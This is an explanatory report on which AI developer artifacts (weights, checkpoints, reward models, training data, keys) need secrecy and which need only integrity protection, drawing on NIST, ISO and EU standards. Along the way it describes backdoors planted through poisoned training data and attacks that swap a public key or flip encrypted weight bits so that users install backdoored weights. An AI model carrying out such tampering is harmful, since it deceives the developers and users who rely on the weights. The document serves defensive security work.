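# Which AI model artifacts need secrecy and integrity protection, and which need only integrity

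## What do confidentiality and integrity mean, and what does an AI developer have to protect?

Information security is the practice of protecting information from people who would read it, change it or cut off access to it without permission. Assets differ in the protection they need. A bank must keep its customers' passwords both secret and correct. A railway wants everyone to read its timetable, but passengers miss their trains if somebody alters the times. Secrecy costs money and slows work, and it gains an organisation little where disclosure does no harm.

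Companies that build AI models hold files of both sorts, and it is not always obvious which is which. The files include the model itself, the data that shaped it, the tests that measure it and the records of how the company made it. The usual word for any file or record that a developer produces or uses in building, testing or running a model is *artifact*. (Some security guidance has a narrower sense. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, define an artifact as "a piece of evidence", such as a signed statement about where a dataset came from.)

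### The three properties

Security engineers work with three properties, which the US Congress defined for federal agencies in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read an asset, or in the statutory wording, "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means that nobody has altered or replaced the asset without authorisation. Congress included authenticity and nonrepudiation in integrity. Nonrepudiation means that whoever produced a message cannot later deny having done so. Availability means that authorised users can access and use the asset when they need it.

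The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government, describes the matching losses in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. Unauthorised disclosure is a loss of confidentiality, unauthorised modification or destruction is a loss of integrity, and disruption of access is a loss of availability. Someone who deletes the only copy of a file without authorisation therefore causes a loss of both integrity and availability.

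Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give an AI example of each loss:

- **Confidentiality:** a thief copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The original file stays where it was, so the developer may not notice.
- **Integrity:** an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase or situation sets off. A coding model with a backdoor might write insecure code only for certain customers.
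- **Availability:** an attacker floods a data centre with traffic until real users cannot get through.

Each property can fail while the others hold. The stolen weights in the first example are still intact and in service. An asset can also need integrity but not confidentiality, like the statute just cited. The Government Publishing Office publishes the text on the open web and attaches an attestation that the document has not been altered since its release.

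Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers and governments have neglected integrity. Companies already have a reason to protect availability because outages cost them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights confidential. They write that integrity has no comparable framework that maps the threats and defines security levels. Booth and colleagues had already partly filled this gap by recommending specific integrity measures for weights and training data, but they mostly left open how developers should implement them and did not define security levels.

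Availability matters for both public and secret assets, so it does little to separate them. The division depends on confidentiality and integrity, which require different tools.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption keeps a file confidential. An encryption program uses a secret key, typically a random string of 256 bits, to turn the file into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The same key turns the ciphertext back into the original file. Encryption protects a file stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file before working with it. Developers therefore add access control, meaning rules about which people and programs may open a file. Access control can also restrict who may write to a file, which makes tampering less likely. However, it does not show afterwards whether someone bypassed the rules, and it does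 not protect copies outside the developer's systems.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and it lets users check the file's integrity. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a one-line note or a terabyte of weights. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A user who has the correct hash can recompute it from a downloaded file and compare. This check is only as reliable as the source of the hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it.

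A digital signature closes that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a mathematically linked public key. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. A signature thus gives assurance that the file came from the signer and has not been altered. NIST's *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes* calls the two together authenticity.

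Hashes and signatures do not keep a file secret. Someone who steals a signed weight file can still run the model, and the signature will still verify.

The opposite mistake, expecting encryption to prevent tampering, is easier to make. NIST describes four common modes of encryption (CBC, CFB, OFB and CTR, which are ways of applying a cipher to a long file) as malleable. An attacker can change the ciphertext and cause predictable changes in the decrypted file. CTR mode shows why. The cipher uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits *k*, and combines it with the original file *p* by flipping each bit of *p* where the matching bit of *k* is 1. With ⊕ for that operation, the ciphertext is

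*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*

and decryption applies the same stream again, because *c* ⊕ *k* = *p*. Now suppose an attacker flips some chosen bits *d* in the ciphertext. Decryption gives

(*c* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* = *p* ⊕ *d*

so the attacker's change passes straight through to the file.

Suppose each byte of an encrypted model file holds one weight as an 8-bit floating-point number, whose first bit is the sign. An attacker who can write to the file and knows how it is laid out can flip the first bit of a byte and turn a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. The attacker needs no key and never learns that the weight was 0.5. Doing this to enough weights would wreck the model. An attacker who already has a copy of the same weights knows *p*, and so could choose *d* to make the file decrypt to any values. Ordinary software is also at risk. NIST cites work by Fujita and colleagues, who altered program files encrypted in CBC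 mode so that decrypting them let an attacker run arbitrary code.

One remedy is a message authentication code, a short check value that depends on both the data and a secret key. A recipient with the same key recomputes the value and rejects the file if it differs. Some encryption methods add such a check to the encryption, and so protect both confidentiality and integrity. In April 2023 NIST decided to revise its standard for the older encryption modes and to add guidance on the importance of authentication. Disk encryption often lacks the check as well. According to NIST, the designers of XTS-AES, a mode for storage devices, left authentication out because it would have made the data larger, though the mode does give some protection against malicious changes. An encrypted disk alone therefore keeps a developer's files confidential but does little to protect their integrity.

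Booth and colleagues accordingly list encryption, hashes and digital signatures as separate measures for protecting weights. A hash or signature can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If an attacker plants a backdoor by corrupting the training data and the developer later signs the finished weights, the signature will verify even though the weights contain the backdoor. Developers therefore have to protect integrity starting with the earliest files.

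### From data to deployment

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developer starts with **training data**. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text and computer code, much of it from the web, which the developer filters and cleans. Later stages use smaller, more carefully chosen collections, such as example conversations that show how the model should answer.

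Training uses the data to produce the model's **weights**, also called parameters, which start as random numbers. At each step the model predicts tokens in a small batch of the data, a program measures the error (the *loss*), and another program, the optimiser, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many steps the weights encode what the model can do. The size of the weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up.

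A model learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules written out by a programmer, which can make tampering harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag an unauthorised change to program code, whereas poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Booth and colleagues add that a developer can rarely track every detail of the data collection, processing, training and fine-tuning that produced the final weights.

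A large training run can last for months, and hardware fails along the way, so the developer saves **checkpoints**, which are copies of the weights made partway through training. A checkpoint usually includes the optimiser's working numbers too, so that the run can resume. The widely used optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint contains at least three numbers per weight. A checkpoint still works as a model without the optimiser's numbers, though an early one is less capable than the final version.

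The run also produces a **training log**. It records the settings, the order of the training data, the loss at each step, errors and restarts, and samples of the model's output during the run. Engineers use the log to find out why a run went wrong and to plan the next one.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model to give answers that people want, often using a **reward model**. Usually, people choose the better of two answers, many times over, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the main model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Customers normally never see the reward model, but its scores influence the answers they receive. A reward model is one kind of *grader*, which is any program, rubric or model that scores outputs in training or testing. Another is a script that runs code the model has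 written and checks whether it works.

Throughout this process, the developer measures progress with **evaluation data**, meaning questions and tasks with their answers and scoring rules. Some of it comes from public benchmarks, which let companies compare their models. The developer also writes some of its own and keeps it in-house.

A developer can deploy a model in two main ways. With *closed weights*, the developer loads the weights onto servers, and customers send questions and receive answers without handling the weights file. With *published weights*, the developer releases the file for anyone to download and run. Many companies do both with different models.

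### An example developer with eleven assets

A fictional developer that has taken both routes holds the following assets.

| Asset | What it is |
|---|---|
| Closed weights | The developer's strongest model: 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte each, or 1 terabyte |
| Published weights | A smaller model that anyone can download: 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes |
| Checkpoints | Saved states from the closed model's training run |
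| Reward model | The model that scored the closed model's answers during training |
| Training data | The text, code and example conversations used for the closed model |
| Training log | The record of the closed model's training run |
| Private test set | Questions and answers that the developer keeps in-house |
| Published benchmark | Questions, answers and scoring rules that the developer has released |
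| Encryption key | The secret key that encrypts the closed weights |
| Private signing key | The key with which the developer signs its releases |
| Public verification key | The key with which anyone can check those signatures |

The words "closed", "private" and "published" describe what the developer has chosen to do with each file, not what protection the file needs. A company may guard something whose disclosure would do little harm, or release something it should have kept secret. The list includes the three keys for comparison, because cryptographic standards already have formal classes for them. The other eight items are AI artifacts, whose classification is less settled.

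### What "classification" means

Sorting these assets by the protection they need is a form of classification, as the term is used in data management. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a NIST draft (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), describes classification as attaching lasting labels to data so that an organisation can manage the data properly. In one of its examples, a single label requires the organisation to encrypt the data, use a mechanism that detects tampering, restrict access to members of a particular group and keep the data for at least two years. Encryption and tamper detection are separate requirements there too. A later draft from the same project, *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026), stresses that an organisation that labels its data learns where the data is, how sensitive it is and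 what protection it will need.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) limits classification as a state secret to information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An authorised official must also find that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The level depends on the expected damage: "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Confidential" for other damage to national security. The levels don't take harm from alteration into account. A private company can put its weights in its own strictest class without making them a state secret. The order's "Confidential" is a level of official secrecy, which is narrower than the confidentiality that a password or a weight file may need.

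## How do security standards decide which assets must be secret?

Cryptography standards have the most explicit rules because cryptography needs both secret assets, such as private keys, which are worthless once a thief has copied them, and public ones, such as public keys, which strangers must be able to read. Standards for government data and office printers make the same distinction in different terms.

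### Critical and public security parameters

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs operations such as encryption and signing. Examples include the chip in a bank card and a code library in a phone. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use modules that meet NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), usually called FIPS 140-3. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme. Private companies may also adopt the standard.

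NIST took the technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), also known as ISO/IEC 19790. The information that a module must protect goes under the name *sensitive security parameters*, of which there are two types:

- A **critical security parameter** (CSP) is security information whose disclosure or modification can compromise the security of the module. Private keys, secret keys and passwords are examples.
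- A **public security parameter** (PSP) is security information that anyone may read, but whose modification can compromise the security of the module. The usual example is a public key.

The testing laboratory atsec lists this grouping as new terminology in its 2020 summary for module vendors, *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)*. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired, states the resulting rule most plainly. A module must protect CSPs from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, modification and substitution, but PSPs only from unauthorised modification and substitution. Substitution means swapping the whole item for another one.

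The ISO/IEC definition of "compromise" also includes unauthorised disclosure of a CSP but not of a PSP. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), which follows the 2012 edition, keeps this distinction. FIPS 140-3 testing uses the 2012 edition with its 2015 corrections, as Schaffer (2020) specifies in *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*.

Secrecy makes a module much more expensive. At the highest of the four security levels in NIST's 2009 draft, a module must detect a break-in through its casing from any direction and immediately erase all unencrypted critical security parameters (CSPs). The draft did not require modules to erase public security parameters (PSPs). The final rules are stricter, as Schaffer's test requirements call for a way to erase every unprotected parameter, including PSPs.

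Certificates are a borderline case. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The 2012 edition lists certificates as examples of CSPs, even though a certificate is useful only if other people can read it. The 2025 edition drops them from the list. By the definitions, a certificate fits better as a PSP, because it must be protected from forgery but can be published safely.

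The other case is the initialisation vector, a number that a module combines with the key so that each message gets a different stream of random-looking bits. The module normally sends the vector unencrypted because the recipient needs it to decrypt the message. In September 2025 NIST's validation programme changed its guidance and told vendors to class the initialisation vector as a PSP when they use GCM, a widely used encryption mode that works like CTR mode with an authentication check added (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, 2025).

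Reading the number gives an attacker nothing. Changing it can be disastrous. If an attacker makes the module use the same number twice with the same key, the module produces the same stream *k* for two different messages, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Combining the two ciphertexts cancels the stream:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

Tampering with a public value lets an attacker who knows or can guess the first message read the secret second message without the key.

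### How a false public key defeats a signature

The same thing can happen with a public key. Suppose the example developer signs its published weights, *W*, with its private key, *S*. Customers check the signature with the developer's public verification key, *P*:

Verify(*P*, *W*, Sign(*S*, *W*)) = valid

An attacker wants customers to install *W*′, a copy of the weights with a backdoor. The attacker cannot sign it as the developer, because nobody knows a practical way to work out *S* from *P*. But anyone can generate a new pair of keys in moments. The attacker does so, calls them *S*′ and *P*′, and signs the altered weights with *S*′. A customer who has the developer's real public key will still catch the fraud:

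Verify(*P*, *W*′, Sign(*S*′, *W*′)) = invalid

So the attacker also breaks into the developer's website and replaces *P* with *P*′. Customers who fetch the key from there now get a different result:

Verify(*P*′, *W*′, Sign(*S*′, *W*′)) = valid

The customers have carried out the check correctly and still installed the backdoor, even though the attacker has not stolen a secret or found a weakness in the signature method.

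The attack leaves evidence. The altered weights will fail verification for customers who saved the real key earlier, and the developer's genuine releases will fail for customers who have the false key. The attack therefore works best against people who are downloading the key for the first time.

A public key used for encryption is open to a similar attack. If a sender mistakes the attacker's key for a colleague's and encrypts a message with it, the attacker can decrypt and read the message, re-encrypt it with the colleague's real key and pass it on without the sender or the colleague noticing.

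Certificates defend against substitution, but to check one, the customer needs the signer's public key, which an attacker could also replace. The chain of certificates therefore has to end in a key that the customer received by another trustworthy route, such as with the computer's operating system. This key is called a trust anchor. Anyone may read it, but if someone replaces it, every check that depends on it fails to protect the customer.

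### NIST's protection rules for keys

FIPS 140-3 covers what happens inside a module. NIST's guidance on managing keys, Special Publication 800-57, also covers keys that are in storage or in transit elsewhere. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, give two main rules in Part 1:

- Integrity protection is mandatory for all key information.
- Confidentiality protection is mandatory for all *secret* key information, such as secret keys, private keys and secret metadata.

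This text is from a draft of Revision 6, on which NIST took comments from December 5, 2025 to February 5, 2026. Revision 5, from 2020, stays in force until NIST completes Revision 6. The main changes that NIST listed for reviewers concern new algorithms and key storage, and do not affect this division.

Barker and Barker then apply the rules to 29 types of key and 11 types of related information. The selection below includes several items that are not keys. A key's "cryptoperiod" is the time during which it is authorised for use.

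| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Period of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private signature key | Yes | Yes | – | Until the end of the cryptoperiod |
| Public signature-verification key | – | Yes | Yes | Until nobody needs to verify the signatures |
| Secret key for encrypting stored data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the end of the data's lifetime or of the cryptoperiod, whichever is later |
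| Password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until replaced or no longer needed |
| Initialisation vector | – | Yes | Yes | Until no longer needed to process the data |
| Key-control information, such as a key's ID and purpose | – | Yes | Yes | Until someone destroys the key |
| Random number | Depends on use | Yes | – | Until no longer needed and destroyed |
| Audit information | – (but access needs authorisation) | Yes | Yes | Until no longer needed |

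All 40 items in the full tables require integrity. Of these, 24 also require confidentiality, and one more may require it, depending on its use. The remaining 15 require only integrity, and ten of those are public keys.

The entry for random numbers shows that an asset's class can depend on its use. A module may use one random number as a secret key and send another openly as an initialisation vector. Inspecting the bits would not reveal which of the two must be secret.

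Audit information, the record of who did what with a key and when, does not fit neatly into either class. It mainly needs integrity protection, because someone who has misused a key will want to remove the evidence. Barker and Barker don't list confidentiality as a requirement, but they do require authorisation for access. An organisation might not want to publish such a record even if disclosing it would not endanger the key.

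The draft also requires what Barker and Barker call association protection, which means an organisation must make sure that the correct key goes with the correct data, application and owner. Integrity in the narrow sense would not be enough against the substitution attack. The attacker's key *P*′ is a working key with no damaged bits, but customers wrongly believe it belongs to the developer.

A key can also need confidentiality and integrity for different lengths of time. Its integrity may matter only while someone still uses it, but a secret key may have to stay secret until it is destroyed. For example, if a developer re-encrypts a set of files with a new key and nobody will use the old one again, altering the old key would do no harm. But an outsider who copied the files before the change could still use the old key to read those copies.

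Organisations can also recover more fully from unauthorised changes than from disclosure. Barker and Barker acknowledge that nobody can absolutely prevent changes to a key, but a good check will detect them with high probability, and the organisation may then be able to restore the original. Detecting that someone has read a secret does not make it secret again. An organisation can replace an exposed key, but a thief who has already used it to decrypt files still knows what they contain.

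### Rating the harm: FIPS 199 and FIPS 200

CSPs and PSPs are yes-or-no categories. Under FIPS 199, the NIST standard for categorising federal information, agencies instead rate the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, each as low, moderate or high. A low impact is a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. A moderate impact is a serious adverse effect, and a high impact is a severe or catastrophic one.

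The standard writes the result as a security category, or SC. Suppose an agency ran the example developer's download server. It might rate the public verification key like this:

SC verification key = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

"NA" (not applicable) here means that disclosure would do no harm. Integrity is high because a false key could lead every new customer to install altered weights. Availability is moderate because customers could not check new downloads until the key was restored. Another agency might reasonably choose different ratings.

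FIPS 199 allows a rating of "not applicable" for the impact of losing confidentiality, but not for the impact of losing integrity or availability. An agency can therefore decide that information doesn't need to be secret, but it must still assume that errors in the information would do some harm.

A computer system usually holds several types of information. For each property, the system takes the highest rating of anything on it. Suppose the download server also stores a list of customers' contact details:

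SC contact list = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

SC server = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

A whole system cannot have an NA rating, as the training company Cybrary notes in its summary of the standard. Even a server that holds only public files has its own passwords and settings to protect.

FIPS 200, the companion standard on minimum security requirements, then sets the system's overall impact level to the highest of the three ratings, a rule known as the high-water mark. The server in the example is therefore a high-impact system, although only its integrity rating is high. According to the cloud vendor Knox Systems, this level determines the minimum requirements that the agency must meet.

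The high-water mark makes it harder to underprotect a system, but the single level doesn't show which property produced it. A server full of state secrets and a server holding only a public verification key could both be rated high-impact. NIST's security control *RA-2 Security Categorization* lets organisations subdivide the three levels for more detail, but the separate ratings for each property are more useful than the overall level for deciding what must be secret. An organisation can also keep public files and secret files on different systems, so that neither raises the requirements for the other.

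### Protected and confidential data in printers

Office printers and copiers store documents, connect to the company network and keep lists of users. Many governments evaluate such products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. A document called a protection profile lists the requirements for a type of product.

Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for Hardcopy Devices* (2015) separates threats to users' documents from threats to the device's own security data, such as passwords and settings. It divides the security data into two types, *protected* and *confidential*. Unauthorised alteration of either type might affect the device's security, but disclosure might do so only for confidential data. A draft for the profile's successor, Common Criteria (2021), requires manufacturers to identify each item's type. It also lists what an attacker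 could do with compromised security data, including posing as an administrator, opening stored documents and redirecting documents elsewhere. The latest version of that successor is HCD-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Hardcopy Devices* (2025), from a group of manufacturers, government agencies, test laboratories and academics.

The copier maker Ricoh used the same two types when it specified the security of its Aficio MP 3352. Its protected data includes users' login names, the date and time settings, and the number of wrong passwords a user may enter before the machine locks the account. That limit needs only integrity. Knowing that it is five helps an outsider very little, because the machine still locks the account after five wrong guesses, but an outsider who could raise it to a million could use a program to guess passwords for hours without locking the account.

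Login names are a less clear case, because an attacker needs a name as well as a password, and a published list of names saves some work. Ricoh nevertheless concluded that disclosure of its protected data poses no security threat. That is reasonable as long as the passwords are strong and the lockout works, but the same list would be more dangerous on a device without a lockout. An asset's class therefore depends partly on the other defences around it.

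### A test with two questions

None of these standards presents its rule as a test, but they all sort assets by the answers to the same two questions:

1. Would harm follow if an unauthorised person read the asset and changed nothing?
2. Would harm follow if an unauthorised person altered or replaced the asset and learned nothing from it?

| Does reading alone do harm? | Does alteration alone do harm? | Class | Names in the standards |
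|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Confidentiality-and-integrity | CSP, secret key information, confidential data |
| No | Yes | Integrity-only | PSP, public key information, protected data |
| Yes | No | Confidentiality-only | None |
| No | No | Neither | None |

The harm from disclosing an asset and the harm from modifying it need to be assessed separately, because one attack can involve both. An attacker who replaces a public key usually reads it too, but reading it would have done no harm by itself. Assessing the two together could lead to the wrong conclusion that the key should have been secret.

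The standards differ on what counts as harm. FIPS 140-3 defines it fairly narrowly, as a compromise of the module's security. FIPS 199 covers harm to an organisation's operations and assets, and to individuals. A customer list is not a CSP, because publishing it would not weaken any module, but an agency could still rate its confidentiality as moderate. Anyone who uses the test must therefore first decide whose losses count. A "yes" also doesn't show how much protection is justified, but ratings like those in FIPS 199 help to decide that.

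Almost no assets need confidentiality but not integrity, partly because people seldom keep information unless someone will rely on it. For example, a hospital keeps a patient's blood type private, but it must also keep the record accurate because a wrong blood type could kill the patient.

Cryptographic secrets need integrity protection for a more technical reason, which is that tampering with a secret can expose it or whatever it protects. If an attacker replaces a secret encryption key with one they chose, they can read every file the owner encrypts from then on, without ever learning the original key.

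Damage to a private key can even reveal the key itself. RSA, a common signature method, relies on a public number *N* that is the product of two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. To save time, many programs calculate one half of the signature using *p* and the other half using *q*, and then combine them. Suppose an attacker corrupts the stored values for the *q* half. The resulting signature *s* is then correct with respect to *p* but wrong with respect to *q*. If *m* is the number being signed and *e* is the public exponent, a part of the public key, then *s*ᵉ − *m* is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, and so

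gcd(*s*ᵉ − *m*, *N*) = *p*

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Dividing *N* by *p* gives *q*, and with both primes the attacker can work out the private key. One faulty signature is enough if the attacker knows *m*. A careful program prevents this by verifying each signature before releasing it.

The retired key described earlier is one of the few examples of an asset that needs only confidentiality. Nobody relies on it any more, but it could still decrypt old files. Backup tapes awaiting shredding are another example. Both kinds of asset needed confidentiality and integrity while they were in use, and they will need no protection once they are destroyed.

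In practice, then, an organisation can assume that nearly everything worth keeping needs integrity, and spend its effort on the first question.

### The example developer's three keys

The **encryption key** protects the closed weights. Anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights, so the key must be secret. It must also be protected from alteration, because the developer could not open its own file with a damaged key, and an attacker who replaced the key with their own could decrypt whatever the developer encrypted next. The key is therefore a CSP and belongs in the confidentiality-and-integrity class. It also needs availability, because without a copy of the key the encrypted weights are lost.

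The **private signing key** is also a CSP. A thief could use it to sign altered weights that every customer would accept as genuine. If the key were damaged, the developer's new signatures would fail, or, with RSA, a faulty signature might reveal the key. Barker and Barker do not require availability for this key type. A developer that loses the key can create a new pair for future releases, and the old public key will still verify the old signatures.

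The **public verification key** can be disclosed safely because nobody can forge a signature with it, and the developer wants as many people as possible to have it. But an attacker who replaces it can pass off any file as the developer's work, so it is a PSP and belongs in the integrity-only class. It may also need protection for longer than the private key. The developer might stop signing with a private key after two years and destroy it, but customers will need the matching public key for as long as they want to check files signed with that private key.

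## What do standards and laws written for AI require?

NIST, the European Commission and the European standards body ETSI have all set out security measures for AI models. Their documents are not laws, though the Commission's code of practice gives companies a way to comply with one. Only NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) explicitly separates artifacts that need both secrecy and integrity protection from those that need only integrity. None of the documents assigns an impact level to each artifact, as FIPS 199 does for types of government information.

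### SP 800-218A

Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A as a supplement to NIST's general guidance on developing secure software. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required NIST to produce it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still plans to build on the guidance. It has always been voluntary for companies, and organisations may adapt or omit items according to their own risks. Each item is a recommendation (something an organisation should do), a consideration (something it should think about doing) or a note.

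Practice PS.1, which has three tasks, contains the main items on secrecy and tampering. Its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised changes to code and data in general, and to prevent theft of code and data "not intended to be publicly accessible".

Task PS.1.1 covers code storage. Booth and colleagues extend it to AI models, weights, reward models, pipelines (the chains of programs that prepare data and train a model) and any other element that needs its "confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability protected". The "and/or" leaves the developer to decide which properties each element needs. They recommend giving each person or program only the access its work requires, storing reward models separately from other models and data, and permitting only indirect access to weights. A researcher with indirect access might send questions to a running model but not be able to open the weights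 file. They also advise developers to consider barring all human access to weights and doing all development in approved environments.

Task PS.1.2 explicitly distinguishes integrity from confidentiality for data used in training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning (the last two are later stages of training). Developers should continuously monitor the integrity of all this data, but monitor confidentiality "for non-public data only". They should also consider storing the data securely for later reference. Booth and colleagues note elsewhere that going back to the data may help engineers find the root cause of a vulnerability.

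Task PS.1.3 applies the same rule to weights and configuration parameters. Developers should monitor the integrity of all of them, but monitor confidentiality "for closed models only". They should keep weights apart from the data, restrict access during development, and add measures in proportion to the risk. Besides encryption, hashes and signatures, Booth and colleagues suggest multi-party authorisation, where several people must approve an action, and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks.

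For the example developer, this means that the closed weights and the private test set need both confidentiality and integrity protection, while the published weights and the published benchmark need only integrity protection. The developer may need to split its training data, because text copied from the public web needs only integrity protection, while example conversations that it commissioned and kept private need both.

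The wording of PS.1.3 could still confuse a developer, because the task is to protect *all* weights from "unauthorized access and modification". Anyone may read published weights, so no reading of them is unauthorised, but the developer has to control who can modify the copy that everyone downloads.

A more serious limitation is that the class depends on what the developer has already decided to publish. Booth and colleagues answer the second question of the two-question test for every artifact (alteration does harm), but they leave the first to the developer and do not say which weights or data ought to be kept secret. A company that published the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would have no confidentiality left to monitor and could still follow the recommendation fully.

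Other tasks add integrity measures. Developers should supply hashes or digital signatures for a released model, its components and its documentation. Before using any training or test data, they should check it for signs of poisoning and tampering, and verify its provenance (where it came from) when they know it. They should also verify components acquired from others, including datasets, reward models and adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour).

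### NIST's unfinished control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards such as limiting access or scanning for vulnerabilities. NIST groups many of them into baselines, one for each impact level. An *overlay* adapts the controls to a particular technology or use. In 2025 NIST began a project called COSAiS to write overlays for AI. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST renamed the project COSIS on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents from before the order keep their old wording.

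The project covers five uses of AI. Four are for organisations that use or adapt generative models, predictive models, single agents or groups of agents. The fifth is for developers and is the most relevant to the artifacts considered here. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to match SP 800-53 controls to the "critical-for-security model artifacts" that Booth and colleagues identify in SP 800-218A. This would give developers detailed controls to go with the brief recommendations in SP 800-218A. NIST has not yet published a draft of this overlay.

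The most developed text is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It uses two scenarios, a model that predicts when equipment will fail and a model that screens job applicants. NIST works through eleven sample controls and lists 48 more that it might include. The sample controls include limiting access and preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. NIST reasons that stolen information about a model helps attackers design better attacks on it. The controls for software and information integrity, provenance and component authenticity are all in the list of 48 and have no explanatory text yet.

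NIST also suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. This may be true for a company that adapts a small model to its own machinery, but it would be a poor assumption for the example developer, whose closed weights, checkpoints and training data could all be stolen during that stage.

The outline uses the FIPS 199 scale. NIST assumes that an organisation has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and has already put the moderate baseline in place. It asked reviewers about this assumption and intends to revisit it. But the rating applies to a whole system, and one system can hold both closed weights and a public verification key. Under the high-water mark, a system is moderate-impact only if no security property is rated high, so an organisation that judged the theft of its weights to be potentially catastrophic would fall outside NIST's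 assumption.

NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. Its project page, updated in October 2026, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline.

### The Cyber AI Profile

A second unfinished NIST project applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft. NIST took comments on it until January 30, 2026, and planned to release a fuller public draft later that year.

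Megas and colleagues write that "New classifications will be needed for AI systems" to rank assets by importance, but they do not propose any. One reason they give is that resources such as the training dataset directly affect how an AI system works and how vulnerable it is, which is not typical of other software. Their data security outcomes cover confidentiality, integrity and availability together, with no separate rule for data that is already public.

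Their advice on integrity is more specific. Organisations should track the provenance of datasets, since a modified dataset could be a sign of poisoning. They should keep tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files to recover from an attack. They should also manage hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose for a model and its training, as strictly as the software.

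For secrecy, Megas and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access while running. This suits a hospital's model trained on patient records, which might reveal details of those records. But the rule works badly for a powerful model trained on public web pages, because it would treat the weights as hardly sensitive, regardless of the harm a thief could do with them. Booth and colleagues more cautiously recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data, then deciding whether to let only people already authorized to see that data access the models.

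### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the EU market. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may also indicate what other countries will expect of developers.

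The security rules are in Commitment 6 and an appendix of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories commit to controlling the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Each company first decides which kinds of attacker it must withstand, including its own insiders, and then chooses measures to match. For unreleased weights, the listed measures include:

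- a registry of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage
- encryption with at least 256-bit security in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
- where appropriate, trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield data while a program uses it
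- restricted physical access to data centres, with regular inspections.

A company may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. It must describe its measures to the EU's AI Office, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights.

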